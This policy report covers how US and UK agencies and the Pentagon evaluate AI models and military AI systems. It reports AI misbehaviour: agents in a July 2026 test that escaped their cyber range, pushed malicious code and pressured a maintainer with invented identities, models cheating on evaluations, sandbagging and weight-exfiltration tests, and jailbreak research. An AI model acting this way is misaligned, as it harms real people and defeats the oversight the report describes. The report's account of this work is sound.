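A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving each of the five domains equal weight. It then put the abilities on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

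The eight-month figure comes from comparing scores like these with the release dates of earlier models. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. V4 Pro did better on DeepSeek's own tests, matching American models that were only about two months old.

To show that it had not manufactured the difference, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a science benchmark to rule out setup errors. The disagreement came mainly from the choice of tasks. On that science benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 Pro 90%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. V4 Pro may have learned from public questions like those on the science benchmark, or it may be weaker at long practical tasks.

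The eight-month figure is not much use to someone worried about a particular threat, because it is a single number for all domains and V4 Pro's performance varies widely between them. The model scored 96% or 97% on the three mathematics benchmarks but an estimated 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. A network defender needs to know what an attacker could do with a model that solves about a third of those challenges, and that does not depend on how American models perform. The defender might also worry more about V4 Pro than about a stronger American model, because V4 Pro's developer cannot withdraw it from people who have already downloaded the weights.

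The cost comparisons have even less to do with misuse. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". In 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this result too, which is some evidence that it does not report only results that favor American companies.

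None of the three published summaries includes a test of whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The science benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, for example with olympiad problems and doctoral-level questions. High scores may correlate with dangerous knowledge, but the benchmarks don't measure it.

### Nuclear and radiological knowledge

Testing AI models for nuclear risks depends on the Energy Department, whose staff and laboratories hold most of the relevant secrets. The version of NIST's TRAINS announcement on the department's website lists the ten laboratories that joined the taskforce. They include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain American nuclear weapons, and Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Idaho, which have long experience with nuclear materials or reactors.

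A basic test would work like one in chemistry. Specialists write questions about steps towards a nuclear weapon, or towards a device that spreads radioactive material, and grade the model's answers. Grading is difficult because graders need to know the right answers, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides to release it. This applies even if a model has worked out the information from public physics.

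The results are therefore sensitive even without the answers. If the department published its questions and showed which ones the model got right, a reader could ask the model those questions and know which of its answers to trust. A single overall score would reveal much less, but a hostile government could still learn from it that a certain model was worth the effort. The questions alone might show which problems American designers consider hard. The department has good reasons to keep nearly everything secret, but this means outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are thorough.

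### "Conventional military capabilities"

The other domains NIST listed for TRAINS are all kinds of protection or things to protect: nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, and critical infrastructure. "Conventional military capabilities" refers instead to what armed forces can do without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Because of that phrase, and because the Pentagon's AI office and the NSA are members, a reader could conclude that the taskforce checks the military's own AI.

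A capability test in this domain would more likely measure what a model adds to someone's military strength. Testers might give two groups of officers the same map and forces and have them plan an attack on a bridge, with only one group using the model. Umpires who didn't know which group had used it would then score the plans. Other tests might measure how well a model identifies vehicles in satellite photographs, or how much it helps an engineer make a commercial drone harder to jam.

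The results would depend heavily on who used the model. A large army already has trained planners and engineers, so a model might save it only some time, but a militia with neither could gain far more. Testers would have to decide whose capability to measure before choosing people for the comparison group.

NIST aims to prevent adversaries from misusing AI, which suggests that the taskforce tests what a hostile force would gain from a model. The taskforce might also want to know what American forces would gain, because NIST wants to maintain American leadership in AI.

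Even a test with American forces would not assess a fielded system. If American officers planned the attack on the bridge 40% faster with the model, the Pentagon would have a reason to consider buying something like it. But the exercise would not have covered the map database, late reports, access rules and legal review that the tool would have to work with at a headquarters.

NIST's wording also points towards testing models, since it describes the taskforce's work as research on and testing of "advanced AI models". The Pentagon and the NSA would be useful members for this work because their staff know which kinds of help would matter in a war and can supply realistic scenarios. The agencies may well use what they learn when choosing products, but they would make those choices outside the taskforce.

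No test descriptions or results in this domain appear to be public, and TRAINS may never have run a test in it.

### The halt to publication

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and to work with other agencies.

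The instruction seems to have been part of a dispute over who controls the testing. According to the article, some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. Others in the administration were unhappy because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House had CAISI take down its May announcement of the three new agreements, which contained no test results. Secrecy about dangerous capabilities would not explain that removal, though it could be another reason for the instruction. Transformer reported in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models as before.

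CAISI had little chance to resist. In April the White House had removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

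Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Publication had not resumed by 8 November, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

The halt does not cover everything that CAISI and NIST produce. In July, NIST announced a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described it as using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. DualChem followed in October, though Scale published it. On 24 November, CAISI asked for public comments on NIST's draft guidance for measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

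CAISI can therefore still publish advice on how to test models, but apparently not the results of its own tests. Its last published assessment of a named model appears to be the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1 May 2026.

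## What the UK AI Security Institute tests

UK AISI looks for many of the same dangers as CAISI, but it publishes more and studies a wider range of behaviour. It had examined more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has continued to publish results on named models since then. In July 2026 it published a preliminary assessment, carried out with CAISI, of the cyber capabilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The assessment concluded that the model trailed the leading closed American ones. US officials had told CAISI a month earlier to stop publishing its own assessments.

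### Areas of research

AISI set out its current programme in *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025. The cyber team first works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, to identify attacks that would do serious harm. It then works out which abilities a model would need to help with such an attack, such as finding flaws in software or writing malicious tools, and builds tasks that test for them. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests. Because these may not show the most a model can do, teams of cyber and AI specialists also work with the model by hand to see how much they can get it to do and how little human help it needs.

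Many of the cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges like CAISI's, but UK AISI gives models more tokens to solve the difficult ones. It allows up to 50 million per attempt, whereas CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro one million on a weighted count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by UK AISI researchers, found that higher token limits substantially raised scores in cybersecurity and several other fields, and that newer models solved harder tasks when they had more tokens.

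To follow progress over time, the institute does use a small fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that this length had doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and that two later models had exceeded the trend. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. These tasks are now too easy to measure how capable such a model is.

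The institute says much less about chemistry and biology, which it calls "dual-use science." It leaves the details out of its published agenda, though it has described one method, in which models work through long-form scientific tasks. In October 2026, it published a finding about protein models with public weights, whose developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training. The institute found this filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone later trained the model further. A government could therefore rely on the filter more against casual users than against people with the skill and data to retrain the model. On the same day, the institute published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting a tool to vetted scientists gives its developer less control than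 it appears to.

The institute's tests on criminal misuse have mainly looked at whether models are willing to help. It worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling money from a company without its auditors noticing. Some requests were openly criminal, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The team reworded them into a larger set, put them to a variety of models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. Each test was a single text exchange, so the results would not show how models respond to a criminal who asks follow-up questions. In early 2026 the institute published a broader method for measuring how much a model can help in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

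The safeguards team attacks AI systems' protections by hand and with automated methods. For a benchmark called AgentHarm, it gave AI agents malicious tasks and found that leading models often complied without any jailbreak. Simple jailbreaks worked on agents too, and the jailbroken agents could still carry out harmful tasks with several steps. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated way to generate jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks are "universal", meaning they work on many different requests.

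Developers receive the findings but can release a model even if the results are bad. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch but did not address the claim about dangerous substances.

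Besides misuse, the institute studies whether autonomous systems might cause harm without anyone asking them to, or escape human control. Its researchers built 50 tasks to test whether a model has the skills it would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. The researchers also test what models are inclined to do, such as whether they would sabotage AI safety research. Another concern is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. If that became common, testers could no longer trust a low score in any of the other areas.

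Two more areas, human influence and societal resilience, concern problems that can arise in ordinary use, such as chatbots that manipulate people and people who rely too heavily on AI. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) describes how AISI's engineers used frontier models defensively, to look for security mistakes in the institute's own cloud platform. This comes fairly close to a deployment evaluation, since the models were doing useful work on a real government system, although it was a research platform and not a military network.

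### "The Last Ones"

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to string together dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can do this, the institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model can attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network in which the attacker already has a foothold and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to McFadyen and colleagues, this involves mapping the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details, moving from machine to machine, establishing further access and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code).

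The testers instruct the model to attack, give it access to the network and let it work on its own. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That is far more text than a model can take into account at once, so it periodically replaces the older part of its record with a summary. The testers tell it whether it has completed the whole task, but not whether it has made partial progress. If it spends hours on a machine that doesn't help it complete the task, it has to infer this from how the network responds, as a human intruder would.

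The testers divided the attack into 32 steps. They report the average number of steps a model completes per attempt and how many attempts reached the end. No model had finished the attack before April 2026, but the testers could still compare models by the number of steps completed. The institute estimates that the full attack would take a human 20 hours. It also warns that human times are an inexact guide to how difficult a task is for a model, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

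Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in April that the model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Average steps, where reported | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
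| Claude Opus 4.6 | No attempts | 16 of 32 | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 of 32 | No attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | – | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | – | 3 of 10 attempts |

Results varied widely around the average of 22 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 never finished. If those three count as 32 steps each, the other seven must have averaged about 18, which is only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed.

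The institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial controls. The newer version was the first model to finish the range.

Both versions had the same name and came from the same developer within weeks of each other, but they were different checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of a model's development). The newer one finished "The Last Ones" twice as often. Ten attempts each is a small sample, but the newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower" also suggests a real improvement. A test result therefore applies to the checkpoint that was tested, and anyone relying on it needs to know whether they have the same one.

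### What the range leaves out

The ranges are small, and AISI pointed out that they lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that the tests do not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The model also starts inside the network, so the test does not measure whether it could have broken in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but the institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

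A model may also be able to do more than its results on the range show. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expects it would have got further with more. An attacker with a larger budget could buy more tokens, but the extra activity might get the attacker detected on a defended network.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a paper by other researchers, measured how much defenders hinder AI attackers. Across several simulated networks, the attackers' success rates were 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with AI agents defending. In a military intelligence scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario, the attacker needed three times as long and took control of 45% fewer machines. These percentages cannot be applied to "The Last Ones", because the networks were different from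 UK AISI's and the defenders were AI models without human security staff. They do suggest that a high score on an undefended range could fall a lot if the range were defended.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also called for tests with active defenders, partly because models may soon solve the undefended ranges too easily for the results to be informative. UK AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring, software that detects intruders, and a live response to attacks.

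### The incident of July 2026 and later results

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent working on a cyber range had reached the real internet and proposed malicious code to an open-source project. It had also used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

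The institute had been comparing a new range with an existing one, in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm in the real world.

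The testers' own choices helped cause the incident. They had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to learn what a capable attacker could do with the models. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. But in other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the scope. The test was designed to measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but it also produced evidence about what a model does without being asked. The institute cautions that it cannot say how likely this behavior is in other conditions. It is also uncertain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

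In September 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Such attacks target software that other people rely on. In October the institute published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

In results from July, the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that solves a task in a way the testers did not intend may get credit for a skill it never used, so the testers have to check the record of each run as well as the score. The institute also found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI had put V4 Pro about eight months behind, but it used different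 tests and covered five domains.

### The partnership with the defence laboratory

The institute's clearest link to the armed forces is its partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). When the UK government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the two would work together "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI". That phrase could cover the risks of the military's own AI as well as an attacker's, but Kyle's letter ten days later tied the joint work to dual-use science, which suggests the government meant an attacker's. Dstl's help would be useful there because defence scientists know a lot about chemical and biological weapons.

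Little else about the joint work is public. In its research agenda, AISI lists Dstl among the partners that help it understand existing threats. Both organisations are also partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together universities, intelligence agencies and industry to strengthen Britain's cyber resilience, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. No title or summary on the institute's blog up to 26 October 2026 mentions Dstl or the Ministry of Defence. This is only weak evidence of how much they work together, because the institute is most secretive about its work on dual-use science, the area Kyle connected with Dstl.

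Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, interpreted the partnership differently. In a statement on the renaming, Khlaaf (2025) wrote that it signalled that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. She noted that large AI companies had recently announced plans to bring their models into national security work. She argued that these models have security weaknesses and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that superficial checks would lead to the models being declared safe before they were ready. In her view, they need independent, safety-critical evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

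The public evidence supports Kyle's narrower account of the joint work better than Khlaaf's reading. She inferred a change of direction from the choice of partner and from what companies were doing at the time, but no document published since shows the institute evaluating a military system. Her warning does not depend on that inference, because the Ministry of Defence could cite the institute's results to support using a model that the institute had tested only for misuse. Her concern about industry also had some basis, since the institute tests Anthropic's models and the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services the same day it announced the institute's new name.

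Ministers' answers in Parliament do not settle the matter. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, was asked whether the government had set a threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Ministry of Defence and three other departments manage the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the thresholds for harm, and that the institute's research supports other departments. This answer presents the ministry as a user of evidence about how AI could be misused and does not cover the ministry's own AI. In an April written answer on AI safety, Narayan (2026) described the institute's role as building an evidence base and said that most AI should be regulated where it is used.

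In the Lords debate of June 2026, a peer asked whether the government would have the institute develop "red lines" for AI systems in the UK, including those the government uses. The minister spoke about the institute's early access to models, its work on alignment and the role of regulators, but did not address government use. In another Lords exchange, which was about the country's preparedness for AI and is also listed in Hansard under *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said the government was ensuring that the institute "does all the necessary tests to ensure safety before any products are rolled out". Read literally, this would include military products, but the minister was answering a question about AI and the economy. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the institute's lack of power to stop a release.

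In July 2025 an MP asked whether the Ministry of Defence had assessed the cyber risks of relying more on AI, and a defence minister replied that the ministry's understanding of threats informs which technologies it adopts and why (Pollard, 2025, in *Defence*). The ministry has its own rules for the AI it uses. No parliamentary answer appears to state whether UK AISI assesses any of those systems, possibly because no member has asked exactly that.

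## How defence and intelligence agencies evaluate the systems they deploy

The US armed forces evaluate weapons and software tools in stages, starting when the requirements are written and continuing after the system enters service. They call most of this work test and evaluation (T&E), which checks that a system meets its requirements and works in realistic conditions. Separate reviews cover cyber security and the law. Officials outside the programme (the team that manages a system's development and purchase) take part at several stages, but nearly all of them work for the Pentagon.

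Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone that can find and destroy enemy radar vehicles, using software that recognises them in camera images.

### Requirements and developmental testing

The Army first has to write testable requirements. "Recognises radar vehicles reliably" is too vague. The Army might instead require the drone to recognise a certain radar vehicle 95% of the time from two kilometres away, in rain as well as sunshine, and limit how often the drone may mistake a civilian lorry for one.

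The main policy for armed systems of this kind is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest published version of a directive first issued in 2012. Under it, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the writing of testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. The under secretary also works with the Pentagon's AI office to turn the department's ethical principles for AI into requirements. One principle is that people must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

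Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's responsible AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of these projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that people should implement the memo but had not made it a formal instruction.

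Developmental testing shows whether a system meets its requirements. Engineers from the manufacturer and the programme start with components and simulations and work up to the whole drone on a test range. They check that it matches its specification, look for unexpected behaviour, and repeatedly attack its software. For a weapon that uses AI, they also have to show that they can quickly reprogram it with new data. If the enemy starts hiding radar vehicles under a new kind of netting, the Army can't wait a year for updated recognition software.

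The programme manager, or a more senior acquisition official, decides whether the results are good enough for the programme to move on. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets standards for these tests and evaluates them from outside the programme. But the under secretary also oversees the AI office, whose job is to get AI into use.

### Operational testing and the cuts of 2025

In operational testing, soldiers like those who will use the drone try to carry out a mission with it in conditions as close to war as a test range allows. Testers might jam its radio link, camouflage the targets and park civilian lorries nearby. A drone that met every technical requirement can still fail this testing, for instance because its operators misread the screen or can't launch it fast enough.

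Each service has its own operational test organisation, separate from the offices that develop and buy equipment. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is more independent and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The director's office approves operational test plans for the largest programmes and any others it chooses to oversee, and judges whether the tests were realistic enough. By law, a major programme can't go into full production until it has completed its initial operational testing. Many AI tools are too small, or are bought too quickly, to come under the office's oversight, so their own service judges the results.

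In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. He wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the change to save more than $300 million a year.

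Some overlap is plausible, since the services run most of the tests themselves. But the office kept its legal duties, so with half the staff, it must now either examine each programme less closely or oversee fewer of them. AI adds to the work because a software update can change how a weapon behaves, and the office directs how much testing such changes need after a weapon's initial operational testing.

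Congress later protected one part of the testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1507 of the act bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams, which attack systems during operational tests, unless he first gives Congress a certification. The provision doesn't replace the analysts who judge whether those tests were adequate.

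The Pentagon is also reorganising its work on autonomous weapons. Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one office will focus on technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force will focus on operational testing, training and deployment. Because the task force will use the drones it tests, it knows what it needs from them, but it also has a reason to pass drones it wants to use soon.

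### Security authorisation and legal review

Before the drone's control station can join an Army network, it needs an authorisation to operate, which is a signed decision that its cyber risk is acceptable. An authorising official decides after reviewing evidence such as the system's security controls, the results of scans and test attacks, and a list of weaknesses still to fix. The official is outside the development team but usually belongs to the same service or agency.

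An authorisation to operate is weak evidence that the software does its job well, because a well-protected network can still run a recognition program that confuses ambulances with radar vehicles.

The Pentagon is adapting these checks to AI. Section 1512 of the 2026 act requires a security policy for all the AI the department uses, according to the Congressional Research Service. The policy must cover jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-based software. In September 2026 the department also introduced rules for programmers who use AI. Teams must record which models and versions they used to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Investigators could use that record to trace a fault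 to a particular version.

Military lawyers separately review whether the drone, used as intended, complies with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. For example, they consider whether its users can aim it at a military target or whether it strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. They rely on the testers for much of the answer, including how often the drone confuses a radar vehicle with a lorry. Commanders and operators, rather than these lawyers, judge at the time whether an individual strike is lawful.

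The lawyers work outside the programme but can come under pressure to be quick. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials should grant interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so some of these details may have changed.

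Hegseth argues that delay is itself a risk, which is true for soldiers whose base is under drone attack. However, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, so approval is the easier choice when a case is doubtful. The memorandum applies only to counter-drone systems.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The drone may need another, higher review, depending on how the Army plans to use it. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If the Army wants the drone to search an area for radar vehicles and attack them on its own, the drone counts as autonomous, and three senior officials normally have to approve it twice.

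The first approval comes before formal development. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff look mainly at the design and the plans. They check that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force
- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator for more input
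- the design and planned use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets
- there are plans for realistic testing, including against an enemy who interferes with the weapon
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second approval comes before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the under secretary for research as one of the approving officials. By then, testing must have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly. Operators must have adequate training and a display they can understand, the legal review must be complete, and someone must be ready to monitor the weapon in service.

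The Pentagon's standard is to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not set a number for all weapons, so the officials must decide how much risk is acceptable for each one. They are advised by a working group with members from the AI office, the operational test office and the general counsel's office, among others. The review is independent of the Army's drone programme but not of the Pentagon, and all the working group's members are government employees or serving military personnel.

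Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons. Systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they fire at objects such as missiles and an operator can intervene. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the first approval no longer covers it.

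The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and for legal review by the service. Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suggest that Congress also ask for notice when a waiver lasts longer than planned, since an old waiver might otherwise go unnoticed.

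Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive's text requires less than that. Basumallik and colleagues, citing Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, point out that a person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

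### Monitoring after fielding

A test result can go out of date after the military deploys a drone, for example if the enemy buys new vehicles or the Army moves the drone from desert to forest. The military service that owns a weapon has to watch for such changes and decide, with the under secretary for research and the operational test office, when the weapon needs more testing. If a software update gives the drone a new way of operating, testers have to examine it and check that the update has not weakened any critical safety feature.

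KJZZ reported that three of the ten officials in the GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent the more than 300 projects. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which could also mean that those teams had looked carefully.

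According to the GAO, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach programmes about the guidelines, had authority to hire 10 people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled only three of those positions and was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Software that recommends targets

Suppose the Army also installs the drone's recognition software at a headquarters, where it searches surveillance images and ranks likely radar vehicles. An officer picks a target from the list, and a piloted aircraft attacks it. The tool is now a decision-support system, and the three senior officials who had to approve the drone may never see it, even though a mistake by the same software could kill the same people.

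The tool can miss the senior review in two ways. The Pentagon could class it as ordinary headquarters software, which would put it outside Directive 3000.09 because it would not be a weapon system. Or the Pentagon could treat it as part of a weapon system, which its dictionary defines broadly enough to include equipment related to a weapon. The tool would then probably count as semi-autonomous, because the directive includes in that category software that cues possible targets or prioritises selected ones, as long as an operator decides what to attack. It would need rigorous testing and a legal review but would be exempt from the senior review.

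The exemption assumes that the officer's decision is a real check, but whether it is depends on how the headquarters works. If the tool proposes 200 targets in an hour and one officer must approve or reject each one, the officer has 18 seconds per target. The officer may also see only the information that the tool used, and so will not notice if that information is wrong.

Errors in the data a system relies on can be deadly. NOTUS reported that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike drew attention to the military's use of AI to help identify targets, although the report does not establish that an AI tool proposed the school. An operational test with the real database and procedures might have caught the wrong label, which an evaluation of the recognition software alone would have missed.

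In June 2026, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the planned revision of the directive. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations.

#### Whether to widen the definition

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues for a wider definition of an autonomous weapon. The current definition depends on what a system does, but people still apply it mainly to the drone or missile that delivers the force. Software that coordinates many weapons is taking over more of the work. Ukraine's Delta system helps manage about 400 types of drone, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. CSIS expects such software to select targets and order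 attacks without an operator soon, so it wants the definition to cover any agent that can do this, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

The proposed definition would close a loophole for software that acts on its own. It might not cover the headquarters tool in the example, because it still requires that no operator intervene. CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". That much wider test would include the tool, but it could also include programs that translate intercepted messages or schedule aircraft, and the senior officials could not review all of those.

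Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a narrower update that would keep the present categories and explain how they apply to difficult cases. One such case concerns the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's example is a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against such a formation, but 20 minutes later the tanks have scattered to hide. May the drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it? If they may, the operator's original choice is no longer a good guide to what they will hit, and it is unclear how far the commander who approved the attack is responsible for a mistake.

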